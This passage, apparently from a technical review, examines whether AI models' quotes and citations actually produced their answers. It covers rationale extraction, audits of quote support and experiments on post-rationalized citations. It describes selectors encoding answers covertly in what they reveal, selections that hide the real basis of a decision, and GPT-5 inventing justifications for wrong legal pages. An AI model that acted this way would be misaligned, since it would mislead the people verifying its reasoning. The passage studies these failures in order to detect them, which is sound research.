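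Repetition also affects what counts as a complete rationale. Glockner and colleagues evaluated sufficiency rather than comprehensiveness because one good sentence is enough to justify the prediction. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, wanted all the relevant evidence. Their method searches for the mask that best explains a trained classifier's prediction. They point out that searching for sufficiency alone finds the smallest sufficient set of words, so they added a term that penalizes a mask if the text it leaves out still supports the same label. Applied to a filing, this would tend to collect every repetition of the revenue figure. That would be a better record of the evidence available to the model, but a worse explanation for someone who wants to check one number quickly.

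### What deletion does to the input

Both scores also depend on the assumption that the model responds to the missing information, not to the unusual form of the edited text. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) tested this in *What to Learn, and How* using BERT, a 2018 language model often adapted for classification. On a reading-comprehension dataset, reducing each text to the words that people had marked as the rationale raised accuracy from 68% to 74%, presumably because it removed distractions. On E-SNLI, a dataset of short sentence pairs, the same reduction lowered accuracy. On all three datasets tested, accuracy was lower when the researchers replaced the hidden words with a mask symbol than when they deleted them. The rationales were the same in both cases, so part of the loss came from how the researchers hid the text.

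Training the model on shortened texts as well, to fix this, can cause the opposite error. After such training, BERT's accuracy on the human rationales in E-SNLI rose to nearly 100%. Carton and colleagues think the model had probably learned to predict the label from the pattern of highlighting. Annotators had to mark words in both sentences of a contradictory pair, but could mark words only in the second sentence of a neutral pair. A model could therefore identify many neutral pairs from where the highlights were, without using the meaning of the words.

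Deletion is probably less disruptive for a current chat model, whose training data includes many excerpts and fragments. A filing with one sentence missing still looks like a filing. But the deletion may leave "This increase" in the next sentence with nothing to refer to, or remove a table row that the total depends on. The model might then become less confident because the document looks incomplete, even if it never used the deleted text.

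Chan and colleagues instead make the two scores part of the training objective. The predictor receives the full input and is trained to depend on the text that the extractor selects. It can still use the rest of the input, so there is no guarantee that its answer depends only on the selected text. Because the model is trained to do well on the two scores, good results on them are no longer independent evidence of faithfulness.

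### The quote-only second pass

Select-then-predict carries over to retrieval-augmented generation without any training:

1. A selecting call receives the question and the retrieved context, and returns quotes.
2. Software checks that the quotes are exact and discards everything else.
3. An answering call receives the question and the surviving quotes, and writes the answer.

The answering call has to be a fresh one. If its prompt includes the earlier conversation, a draft answer or a label such as "evidence of strong growth", the selecting call can pass on information that the reader never sees. Document titles and dates are a milder case of the same problem. If the answering call needs them to tell which company and year a quote concerns, the system should show them to the reader too.

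If the developer gets this right, the design guarantees that the answering call received no retrieved text except the quotes. Any other sentence in the filing could affect the answer only by affecting which quotes the selecting call chose.

The answering call can still use the model's parametric memory. The sufficiency score is now zero because the rationale is the full context. Comprehensiveness becomes the answer's probability with the quotes minus its probability with the question alone. If those probabilities were 0.88 and 0.80, the quotes would have added only 0.08. A developer can measure this by running the answering call once without any quotes, much as Glockner and colleagues let their model answer without a sentence. The quotes will probably add least for large companies, because models tend to memorize their revenue better.

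The reason for selecting those quotes is also hidden. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that one can't readily tell why FRESH selected a particular rationale or how its classifier used it. The same is true here, and the selecting call uses a large language model that can draw on the whole context and its own memory. The post-rationalization that Wallat and colleagues described could therefore still occur in the selecting call, where a reader who inspects only the answering call won't find it.

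### Telling a model to ignore text and removing it

A simpler design leaves the full context in the prompt and instructs the model to answer only from its quotes. The two designs differ when the quotes are incomplete, for example when the model answers the growth question after quoting the revenue sentence but not the note about the acquired business.

With an instruction, the model may still use the note and correctly answer 1.9%, which the quote can't explain. With removal, the answering call would most likely calculate 6.6%. This is wrong, but the quote fully explains it, and a reader who knows about the acquisition can work out what is missing. Removal can make the answer less accurate while making the explanation more complete, a tradeoff that Chan and colleagues also observed in classifiers. For someone who only wants the growth rate, the instruction may well be better.

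The reader could not tell the two designs apart on the simpler revenue question. An auditor can confirm removal by reading the stored prompt of the answering call, but determining whether a model obeyed an instruction requires experiments.

### How a selector can signal the answer

Removal has a more fundamental weakness because the selector processes the full input. It can compute the answer first and then encode it in the choice of what to keep.

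Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) demonstrated an extreme case in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, using images of handwritten digits. They trained a selector and a predictor together and let the selector reveal only one of each image's 784 pixels. The predictor still identified the digit 96.0% of the time. One pixel can't show the difference between a 3 and an 8, but its position can serve as a code. The selector recognized the digit and revealed a pixel in a position that the predictor had learned to associate with that digit. When a model that hadn't learned the code received the same pixels, its accuracy was 11.4%, about the same as guessing among ten digits.

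They also proved that the training objective favors encoding the label in the choice of features. If the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as labels, and the penalty grows with the number of features revealed, then the optimal solution reveals at most one feature. The choice of a quote can encode an answer in the same way, since choosing one sentence from a filing of 2,000 can convey about 11 bits (log₂ 2,000) and a yes-or-no answer needs only one.

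Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, looked for signs of this in text classifiers. They tried to predict each model's decision from the mask alone, without any words. On news articles with four possible topics, where guessing would be right 25% of the time, they succeeded 41.4% of the time for the Lei design and 35.35% for FRESH. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the predictors were reading a code. Important words may naturally appear in different positions in sports and business stories. But the results show that masks can carry information about the answer, even when the selector and the predictor train separately.

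They also describe how, even without a code, a selector can base its decision on one span and pass on another that will lead the predictor to the same conclusion. Their example is a review that calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but its length disappointing. A selector might classify the review as negative because of the word "Iran" and pass on only "disappointed". The predictor's decision then looks reasonable, and readers can't see the prejudice behind it.

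Text that determines which passage is relevant can disappear from an explanation in a similar way. Jethani and colleagues call such inputs control flow features. One of their examples is a blood test that determines whether doctors should look at a heart scan or a chest X-ray. A selector can use the test result to choose the appropriate image, then reveal only that image. In a filing, the equivalent might be a notice that the company has restated last year's accounts. The selecting call could use the notice to choose the corrected figure, then quote only the figure. The quote would support the answer without showing the reader why the model chose that figure over the original.

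### How far the remedies go

To fix this, Jethani and colleagues train the predictor on random selections, keeping each feature with a probability of one half. Random selections contain no code, so the predictor can't learn one. On the digits, their method REAL-X reached 93.8% accuracy, and an independently trained evaluator reached 86.7% from the same pixels. Two radiologists who compared explanations of 50 chest X-rays also ranked REAL-X well ahead of three methods that train both parts together.

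Training a new predictor on the selector's output doesn't work as a check, because the new predictor can learn the same code. FRESH trains its classifier this way, which may help explain why separate training didn't eliminate the signal that Jacovi and Goldberg found.

Training the predictor on random selections deals with codes but not with the movie-review problem, because "disappointed" really does suggest a negative review and the predictor would still draw that conclusion from it. The penalty on leftover text that Brinner and Zarrieß use is more promising here. If the word "Iran" led the classifier to its decision, the leftover text will still point to the negative label until the mask includes that word. With a language model, though, the leftover text may appear to predict the answer only because the model learned the answer during training.

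In a quote-only second pass, leakage through an elaborate code seems unlikely if a developer just prompts two off-the-shelf models, since nothing has trained them to develop one. The risk would be greater if the developer trained both calls together and rewarded them only for correct final answers. Using models from different providers, and having software put the quotes in document order, would remove some of the opportunities for leakage.

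One-sided selection is the more realistic danger because it needs no coordination. If the question is whether a company is financially healthy, the selecting call could reach a favorable answer and return five encouraging sentences. Any competent model or person would answer yes after reading only those. The risk is greatest for questions that require weighing evidence. Glockner and colleagues' model, which was not trained on human rationales, classified movie reviews with 60.6% accuracy from the single sentence it selected as most convincing, compared with 90.1% for a model that read the whole review. They attribute the lower accuracy mainly to reviews containing evidence for both verdicts.

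Jacovi and Goldberg propose changing the order to predict, select and verify. The model answers from the full context, a selector looks for evidence, and the predictor then checks that the evidence alone leads to the same answer. This doesn't reduce accuracy, because the model never has to answer from an extract. However, the quotes can no longer be said to have produced the answer. The system should present them to readers as evidence for a decision the model had already made.

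## Audits of the wording, support and completeness of quotes

An audit checks the quotes in a batch of a system's answers against the sources. It can measure how often the quotes are exact and how often they support the claims beside them, but not whether the model used the quotes to reach its answers. In recent audits, large models nearly always copied the words correctly, but far less often quoted enough to establish everything they claimed.

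### GopherCite's human ratings

Menick and colleagues did an early audit in 2022, when they built GopherCite. The system sent each question to Google Search, and the model wrote an answer with a quote from one of the resulting pages. Paid raters judged whether the answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply in a conversation, and whether the quote supported it. The quote had to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. If the rater needed any other information, or knew that the answer was false, the answer counted as unsupported.

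The best version of GopherCite gave plausible and supported answers to 80% of 115 factual questions and 67% of 121 questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. With so few questions, both figures are uncertain by six or seven percentage points either way. Reference answers paired with paragraphs chosen by human annotators scored 83.5% on the factual questions, so GopherCite came close to the human standard. But this version generated 64 answers to each question, and a second model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, chose one. The first answer generated was plausible and supported only 50.4% of the time.

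The system could also decline a question when the second model gave its answer a low score. When GopherCite attempted only the 70% of questions with the highest-scoring answers, more than 90% of its factual answers and more than 80% of its explanations passed.

Making quotes exact does little to ensure that they support the answer, as one comparison shows. On the Reddit questions, Menick and colleagues gave the original Gopher a few worked examples and used constrained decoding to keep its quotes exact. Only 20.7% of the answers were plausible and supported. When Gopher wrote just the answer and a program attached similar sentences from the web page, 42.1% met that standard. The comparison isn't clean, because the program also chose among eight candidate answers, but inexact wording clearly didn't cause the first method's lower score.

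A quote can support an answer that is false. GopherCite's answers were rarely truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out false answers, and its training brought no improvement. A web page can repeat a myth, describe a fictional world or carry an advertisement. For example, the slogan "Red Bull gives you wings" is easy to find and quote exactly, and read literally it supports the answer that Red Bull gives people wings. Raters would catch this error because they already know the claim is false, but they would be less likely to catch a false statement about an obscure company.

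### From a claim to a fully supporting quote

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited fourteen newer models in *Verifiable by Construction*. They are not the team that trained models to quote Wikipedia. They had a language model write 222 questions from 74 subsections of four clinical guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. For each subsection, one question asks for a fact, one describes a patient, and one asks how to discuss the matter with a patient. Every model received the same retrieved sections, so differences between models do not come from the search step. The researchers prompted each model to write two or three short sentences, with a short verbatim quote after each claim.

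The audit then puts each answer through a series of checks, which the paper calls a funnel:

1. A language model picks out the sentences that make a checkable clinical claim.
2. Software checks whether each of these sentences has a citation. A citation counts only for the nearest claim sentence before it.
3. Software checks whether the quote occurs in the cited section, allowing for differences in formatting and for ellipses.
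4. A language model acting as judge reads the question, the sentence and its exact quotes, and decides whether the quotes support all, some or none of the sentence, or contradict it.

The table shows how many claim sentences remain after each check, for seven of the models.

| Model | Has a citation | Has an exact quote | Quotes support at least part | Quotes support all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100.0% | 99.1% | 98.9% | 78.3% |
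| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 97.7% | 37.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 97.3% | 33.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 47.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.6% | 36.3% | 31.8% | 13.2% |

Prompting alone got exact quotes from most models. All 1,065 of Claude Opus 5's quotes passed the check, and 99.5% matched character for character. Eleven of the fourteen models attached an exact quote to more than 90% of their claim sentences. The other three were small models, which failed in different ways. Only 69.0% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotes passed the check, and it tended to add closing remarks without a citation.

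GPT-4.1-mini often put all its citations at the end of the answer. If each citation could count for up to five preceding claim sentences, the share of these sentences with a citation would rise from 49.6% to 86.3%, so some of the model's poor score comes from the rule for matching citations to sentences. But a reader would also have trouble telling which sentence each quote belongs to when five appear in a row at the end.

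### Why most of the shortfall is partial support

Claude Opus 5 wrote 645 claim sentences with at least one exact quote. The judge found full support for 244 of them, partial support for 399 and no support for 2, and found no contradictions. When the quotes fell short, they were almost always relevant but covered only part of the sentence.

Across all fourteen models, about 87% of the shortfalls were what Zhang and colleagues call unsupported additions, where the sentence included a detail that wasn't in the quote. In another 9%, the sentence was stronger than the quote, for example by turning "may consider" into "should". In the rest, the sentence extended advice to a wider group of patients or presented an association as a cause.

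In a typical addition, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should be counseled about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day from 12 weeks' gestation to reduce her risk of preeclampsia. The quote covers the counseling, the dose and the purpose, but not the starting week. That week may well be correct, but a nurse would have to open the guideline to check it.

Partial support is common partly because the audit judges whole sentences, which can contain several claims. A sentence has full support only if the quotes establish every claim in it, and partial support if they establish at least one but not all. Suppose each claim independently has a 90% chance of support from the quotes. A sentence with three claims then gets full support 73% of the time, and a sentence with six gets it 53% of the time. The chance that a three-claim sentence gets no support at all is 0.1%. Real claims aren't independent,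 but the audit found the same pattern of many partial verdicts and almost no complete failures.

Longer sentences should therefore do worse, and they do:

| Length of sentence | Claude Opus 5, full support | GPT-5.4, full support |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 words | 59.3% | 81.0% |
| 25 to 34 words | 42.6% | 76.4% |
| 35 words or more | 28.1% | 72.1% |

These rates cover only sentences with an exact quote. Sentence length explains only a small part of the gap between the models. About 52% of Claude Opus 5's sentences had 35 words or more, compared with 29% of GPT-5.4's. If Claude Opus 5 had written the same mix of lengths as GPT-5.4 and kept its own success rate at each length, its overall rate would have risen from 37.8% to about 44.5%, still far below GPT-5.4's 76.9%.

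The two models also quoted similar amounts. Claude Opus 5 attached about 1.2 characters of quotation for every character of its claim sentences, and GPT-5.4 attached about 1.3. GPT-5.4 either chose quotes that fitted its sentences better or wrote sentences that stayed closer to its quotes, but the audit cannot show which.

### How firm the support figures are

The judge was DeepSeek V4 Flash, one of the fourteen language models tested. Two of the paper's authors labeled 70 sentences without seeing its verdicts. They agreed with the judge in 91.4% and 88.6% of cases, and with each other in 91.4%. Whenever either author disagreed with the judge, the author rated the sentence as better supported. Of the 30 sentences the judge called partially supported, they called four and five fully supported, respectively. If the same proportions held for Claude Opus 5, its full-support rate would be about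 45% to 47% rather than 37.1%.

The ranking of the models depends less on the choice of judge than the exact rates do. GPT-5.4 scores about twice as high as Claude Opus 5 under every judge. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, 76.3% of GPT-5.4's sentences with exact quotes were fully supported, compared with 38.9% of Claude Opus 5's. With Grok 4.3, a stricter judge, the figures were 64.1% and 29.6%.

Zhang and colleagues also ran each model three times. Claude Opus 5 scored 37.1%, 43.4% and 43.2%, so its headline figure is the lowest of the three. GPT-5.4 scored 75.6%, 81.3% and 78.5%.

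The prompt also affected the results because it asked for a short quote, which discourages a model from covering every detail. When the researchers instead asked for a passage that supports every point of the claim, the share of claim sentences with full support rose to 54.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 88.2% for GPT-5.4, and quotes across all the models became about 27% longer. A developer can make this change by editing one line, but it still left nearly half of Claude Opus 5's claim sentences without full support.

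These are also fairly favorable conditions. The questions came from the guidelines, so the guidelines contained the answers, and the search step usually found the right section. Questions from real clinics might have no answer in the documents, and a model might then be more likely to present a quote as supporting more than it does.

### Evidence the model read but did not quote

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the missing evidence was available. For each sentence with an unsupported addition, a language model searched the sections that the answering model had read and copied out supporting passages. Software checked that the copies were exact. For Claude Opus 5, the search found the missing support for 316 of 345 sentences, which raised the share of sentences with full support from 37.1% to 85.1%. The share for GPT-5.4 rose from 75.6% to 92.7%. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached only 38.6%,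 because many of its sentences had failed earlier checks.

Most of the additions were therefore not invented. In the aspirin example, a reader who searched the guideline would probably find the starting week. However, the human annotators labeled the original quotes but not the recovered passages, so the 85.1% depends on a language model's assessment that the passages support the whole sentence.

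The test suggests that the draft-then-quote method in Anthropic's guide would work well as a repair, using a second call to look for quotes that cover the details without one. Readers could then check much more of the answer, though the added quotes would be post-rationalization.

The recovery test doesn't show where the model got its details. The American Heart Association and the American Diabetes Association publish these guidelines openly, and versions of their advice were very likely in the models' training data. A model could have taken the advice to start aspirin at 12 weeks from its training data, and the search would still have found the passage in the guideline.

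### Selecting the right text to quote

An extractive system answers only with quotes, so it adds no text of its own that the quotes might fail to support. It can still select the wrong words, however. *ACL-Verbatim* tests for this on research papers about language technology. The authors paired each of 20 search queries with the five passages that their search step returned for it, making 100 pairs. They judged 47 of the passages relevant and marked the spans that best answered the query. They found nothing worth quoting in the other 53.

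They scored each extractor on individual words. Precision is the share of extracted words that the annotators had marked. Recall is the share of marked words that the extractor found. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low.

| Extractor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier (150 million parameters) | 65.4% | 45.4% | 53.6% |
| GLM-5, the language model with the highest F1 | 44.5% | 53.8% | 48.7% |
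| Mistral Small, with a prompt that encourages broad selection | 34.2% | 73.0% | 46.6% |

The small classifier won mainly by extracting nothing from irrelevant passages. It extracted nothing from 60 of the 100 passages, while Mistral Small with the broad prompt extracted nothing from only 35. Since 53 passages were irrelevant, Mistral Small must have quoted from at least 18 of them, and the classifier must have extracted nothing from at least 7 relevant passages.

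One query asked how many training examples remained after downsampling (discarding some data to balance a dataset). A retrieved passage gave many statistics about a dataset but didn't mention downsampling. The classifier correctly returned nothing, but some other extractors quoted the dataset sizes, which a hurried reader could easily mistake for the answer.

Which error is worse depends on the user. An analyst looking for every mention of a lawsuit would probably prefer high recall and put up with irrelevant quotes. Someone who wants a single figure is better off with a system that returns nothing when the figure isn't in the documents.

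The five-point lead in F1 is weak evidence that small classifiers are better in general, because it comes from only 20 queries and the language models tested did not include the largest commercial ones. The authors also chose the classifier's settings by its score on these same 100 pairs, which probably raised its score a little. The correct answer is also uncertain. For one query about parsing algorithms, the annotators cut a 4,700-character passage to a single 92-character sentence but kept 76% of another passage. The authors acknowledge that only a specialist might be able to judge such cases reliably, and they had limited means of measuring agreement between annotators. A second person marking the same passages could also score well below 100%.

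The paper's title describes its question answering as "hallucination-free", which is accurate about the wording, because every word the system returns comes from a source document. It does not mean that the quotes answer the question. Annotators had not marked about a third of the words that the best extractor returned, and the extractor missed more than half of the words they had marked.

### VerbatimRAG on patients' questions and long answers

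*ACL-Verbatim* is built on the VerbatimRAG software, which other tests have compared with systems that write freely. In the ArchEHR-QA 2025 competition, systems answered patients' health questions from excerpts of their clinical notes. The test set had 100 cases, according to *heiDS at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (2025), a paper by another entrant. Kovács and colleagues entered the original VerbatimRAG, with its model-written templates, which scored 42.01% overall and ranked in the top ten on the core metrics. *DKITNLP at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (Kadusabe, 2025) reports that the organizers' baseline, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, scored 30.7%. Copying sentences therefore did not put VerbatimRAG at a disadvantage against this much larger model, though its score was still far from perfect.

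In *Evaluating Extraction-Based RAG*, Kunerth (2026) tested VerbatimRAG on CLAPNQ, a set of questions that need long answers. Given the correct passage, VerbatimRAG scored 57.2 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the wording an answer shares, in order, with a reference answer. That matched the best model trained specifically for the task. ROUGE-L may favor an extractive system here because the reference answers are based on sentences selected from the passages.

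When VerbatimRAG had to find the passages itself, it did slightly worse than the best system that writes answers in its own words. Kunerth attributes this to VerbatimRAG being unable to correct search errors while generating an answer. A language model that receives the wrong passage can sometimes answer from what it learned in training, whereas a system that only extracts quotes must quote the wrong passage or return nothing. The extractive system therefore misses some correct answers, but it also avoids the unsourced answers that quotes are supposed to prevent.

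Kunerth also compared the answers by hand and found that VerbatimRAG's were more concise and closer to the sources, but less complete and less coherent.

### What an exact quote can leave out

An incomplete quote does more harm when the missing words would change its meaning. Suppose the invented filing also contained the text in this table.

| What is missing | Quoted words | Omitted words |
|---|---|---|
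| A qualifier | "The company expects to repay the loan in fiscal 2026" | "if it completes the sale of its warehouses", at the end of the same sentence |
| An exception | "All divisions were profitable in fiscal 2025." | "Division results exclude restructuring costs.", in a footnote |
| Contrary evidence | "Management believes that cash is sufficient for the next twelve months." | "There is substantial doubt about the company's ability to continue in business.", in the auditor's report |

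Every quote is exact, and a judge who saw only the quote would rate an answer that repeated it as fully supported. Requiring whole sentences would prevent the omission about the loan, but not the other two.

The audits described so far are unlikely to catch this. The judge in *Verifiable by Construction* sees only the question, the claim and the quotes. This is the right test of whether a reader could check the claim on the spot, but it can't reveal that the footnote is missing. The model that scored GopherCite's answers also saw only the selected quote, because Menick and colleagues wanted it to have the same information as human raters. The scoring therefore did not directly discourage quotes that were misleading out of context. Menick and colleagues acknowledge that GopherCite could select misleading evidence even from authoritative sources.

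Recall in *ACL-Verbatim* measures omission but gives every word the same weight. If an annotator marked both the revenue sentence (15 words) and the note about the acquired business (11 words) for the earlier question about the growth of existing businesses, a system that quoted only the revenue sentence would have a precision of 100%, a recall of 58% and an F1 of 73%. This F1 is higher than any extractor achieved in *ACL-Verbatim*, but a reader who relied on the quote would calculate a growth rate more than three times too high.

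A more direct test would run the judge twice, once with only the quotes and once with the whole source. If the claim passes with the quotes alone but fails with the whole source, the quotes omit something important. This test would take more compute, and the judge would need to be able to notice the one sentence that matters in a long document.

### Judges that accept the right topic

Language models are not yet reliable at a much simpler version of that job. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested whether models could tell when a legal citation doesn't support the statement it accompanies. Lawyers usually cite a case together with a page number. Verma took real citations from US court opinions and legal briefs and replaced either the whole case or only the page number. Fourteen model configurations then received the legal text and the cited material, and were asked whether the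 citation was on point. When the citation included a page number, the models received only that page or page range.

The models caught 93% to 100% of the errors when the citation pointed to an unrelated case. When it pointed to the wrong page of the right case, they caught only 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. Even with extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 missed 40% of the wrong pages in court opinions and rejected 13.1% of valid citations. Some wrong pages may have supported the statement by chance, so the true miss rates could be somewhat lower. Legal analysts who labeled a small sample for Verma agreed with the expected answers 84% to 88% of the time.

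In one example, a court opinion quoted an earlier case about a Trump casino for the principle that "statements must be analyzed in context". Verma changed the cited page from 364, which was correct, to 371, which discusses competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and claimed that the page "explicitly says" something about considering a misrepresentation in context, although no such words appear there. GPT-5 invented a justification of this sort for about two thirds of the wrong pages it accepted.

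A simple string comparison would have caught many of these errors. When the legal text contained a verbatim quote and GPT-5 accepted the wrong page, the quoted words were absent from that page 92% of the time. A system that verifies quotes should therefore run the string check first and use a language model only to judge what the words support.

Verma also tried a stricter prompt, which told the models to look for the quoted words and not to accept a page merely because it was on the same topic. On court opinions, this raised the share of wrong pages that GPT-4.1 caught from 38.4% to 66.2%, but it also raised the share of valid citations it rejected from 11.2% to 22.7%. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 51.5% of the wrong pages, up from 36.5%, with hardly any more false alarms. Most models rejected more citations under the stricter prompt, whether or not the page supported them.

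The study tests models as checkers rather than as writers of quotes, and newer models may do better. But the same weakness could easily affect a model that selects quotes from company filings, where many passages share a subject and differ only in the year, the division or the accounting basis. It also matters for audits that use a language model as the judge. The judge in *Verifiable by Construction* had an easier task because it assessed short quotes instead of full pages, and its errors in the human check tended to give too little credit.

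Verma's test also does not cover a serious form of omission in legal work. A cited page may fully support a statement even though a later court overruled the decision. The evidence of the overruling is in a different document, so neither the string check nor a careful reading of the cited page would reveal it. The same problem arises in medicine when an exact quote comes from a guideline that has since changed.

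### Distorted and unsuitable sources

The widest audit covers ordinary web search. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put 11,200 questions from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites to ten models from five providers and compared 761,495 sentences that carried a citation with the text of the cited pages. The citations link to sources without quoting them, so the results show how models cite when they are not required to quote.

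A language model graded each sentence on a five-level scale. The middle levels were for sentences that had some basis in the source but had, for example, dropped an important qualifier or reversed the direction of a claim. Seo and colleagues count the two lowest levels as distorting the source, and 30.6% of the citations fell there. Most sentences were at either end of the scale, with full support or no basis in the source.

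This seems to contrast with the clinical audit, where partial support was common, probably because the graders saw different amounts of text. Seo's grader could find a missing detail anywhere on the cited page, whereas the clinical judge had only the quotes. When Zhang and colleagues searched the full sections, most of their partial cases also became full support. The clinical models also had the relevant guideline sections in their prompts and clear instructions to rely on them, which probably made pure invention rarer.

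Some of the apparent inventions in the web audit may be technical errors, since the text a program extracts from a page can differ from what the search tool showed the model. Seo and colleagues evaluated only the pages they could download, which covered 63.2% of the citations. The 30.6% is about 233,000 sentences and doesn't include problems with the sources themselves.

Those problems were nearly as common. In 27.1% of cases, the type of source was poorly suited to the subject, such as a personal blog for a medical question. On a question about fish oil and vitamin A, all ten models reached the same conclusion. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health and represented it accurately. Models from Perplexity and Google cited marketing blogs, and 80% to 100% of their citations distorted the cited page.

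Models that represented their sources accurately did not necessarily choose good ones. GPT-5 chose an unsuitable type of source in 8.0% of cases and distorted what it cited in 42.3%, while a Claude Haiku model chose unsuitable sources in 30.1% and distorted what it cited in 12.3%. Differences between providers accounted for 96% of the variation in source suitability, so Seo and colleagues suspect that search tools affect suitability more than the models do.

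Requiring exact quotes would help prevent sentences that have no basis in the page, because the model would have nothing to copy. It would not exclude unsuitable sources, since a model can quote a marketing blog as exactly as a government report. Restricting the search to a fixed collection, such as a company's own filings, removes the blogs. But the collection may still contain last year's filing or a version the company later corrected, and a quote from either would pass every check on its wording.

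## Experiments on whether the quoted text produced the answer

To find out whether a model used the text it quotes, researchers have to change that text or something near it and run the model again. In the best-known experiment, researchers plant a few words of the model's answer in another passage and check whether the model then cites that passage. This shows that a model can cite a passage just because it contains words from the answer, but it doesn't show where the answer came from. Tests that remove or alter the cited text give better evidence of that, but researchers have mostly applied them to source markers, whole documents and chains of thought rather than to exact quotes.

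### What makes a citation faithful

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues refined their 2024 preprint's definition of a faithful citation in the published version, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (2025). The document must still have been in the retrieved context, but it must now support and causally affect the claim behind the cited statement, rather than the statement itself. This matters because the model they studied attaches citation markers to very short phrases. In an answer about penguins, the cited statement might be just the word "tallest", while the claim is that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world.

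Wallat and colleagues derive two tests from the definition. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either change its statement or reach it in another way, for example from a different document or from memory. If someone adds irrelevant documents, the citation should stay the same as long as the answer does. They ran only the second test. An unchanged answer can still pass the first test, so they think running it properly would require a better understanding of the model's internal processes. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) investigates those processes using the same definition.

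### Planting the answer in another passage

The experiment used Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents. The 1,444 questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real user questions with answers in Wikipedia. The probe has four steps:

1. The search step returns five passages of about 100 tokens each, and the model writes an answer with citations. Asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, it answers "Carl Weathers" and cites passages 1 and 2.
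2. The researchers append the cited phrase, "Carl Weathers", to a passage that the model did not cite for it.
3. The model answers the question again with the altered passage in its context.
4. If the phrase appears in the new answer, the researchers check whether the model now cites the altered passage for it.

In this example, the altered passage was about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address and ended mid-sentence with the actor's name. Command R+ cited it alongside the two original passages.

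| Passage that received the phrase | Cases | Phrase reappeared in the answer | Model cited the altered passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random passage | 1,344 | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Passage the model judged relevant but did not cite | 702 | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Passage the model cited for something else | 829 | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The percentages are out of the cases in which the phrase reappeared, and they are the same in the preprint and the published version. Wallat and colleagues write that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but this overstates the result. The 57% is the rate at which planted phrases attracted a citation, not an estimate of how many of the model's ordinary citations point to documents it didn't use.

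The published version adds a test of whether the altered passages that the model had cited contained enough information to produce the answer, in which case citing them might be legitimate. When the researchers gave the model such a passage alone, it produced the phrase again in only 14% to 21% of cases, compared with roughly 30% to 40% when it was given the documents it had originally cited. They conclude that most of the altered passages did not contain the claim.

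The same check weakens the case that the model answered only from memory. The model repeated the phrase about twice as often with the original documents, so those documents probably helped produce some of the answers that the study counts as post-rationalized. The difference could also arise because a model is less likely to answer from memory when its only passage is irrelevant.

Surprisingly, the phrase usually did not reappear even with all the originally cited documents. Wallat and colleagues suggest that unstable text generation is partly responsible. If answers change this easily, researchers need to measure how often the outcome occurs without the planted words.

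### A control for the probe

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added such a control and repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model than Command R+. Their prompt required exactly one citation per sentence, so Qwen could cite the altered passage only by dropping its original citation, whereas Command R+ could keep the original and add another.

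In one case, the model answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then appended "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article was still in the context.

They calculate an attributable rate:

attributable rate = P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | no words planted)

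The second term is the control. It must be zero for relevant passages that the model did not cite. Without the planted words, the context is the same as the original, and the software always picks the most probable token, so the model repeats its original answer, which didn't cite the passage. The researchers had to measure the control for random passages, because the model might cite a passage from another question even without planted words. This happened in only 17 of 7,625 runs.

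For passages that the model had already cited for something else, the result depends on which citations the researchers count. If they count a citation anywhere in the answer, the control is 100%, because they chose passages that the model had already cited. After planting, the model cited these passages in 79% to 90% of cases. These high rates alone are not evidence of widespread post-rationalization. The attributable rate is negative, between −10.4 and −21.1 percentage points, because some of the citations disappeared when the researchers changed the text.

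Counting only citations for the planted claim lowers the control rate to almost zero and puts the attributable rate between 10.6 and 19.7 points. Only one of the four datasets had enough questions to measure this reliably. Wallat and colleagues also looked for a citation attached to the selected statement, so the 100% control rate does not invalidate their 55% result.

The table shows Khan and Bhuyan's main measure, the attributable rate for relevant but uncited passages. The remaining three models are search agents that other researchers trained from the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher reward. The main reward was for correct final answers.

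| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The first three datasets use Wikipedia. RAGTruth uses other web text and has longer answers, and its rates are much lower. This suggests that rates measured on one collection won't hold for another, such as company filings.

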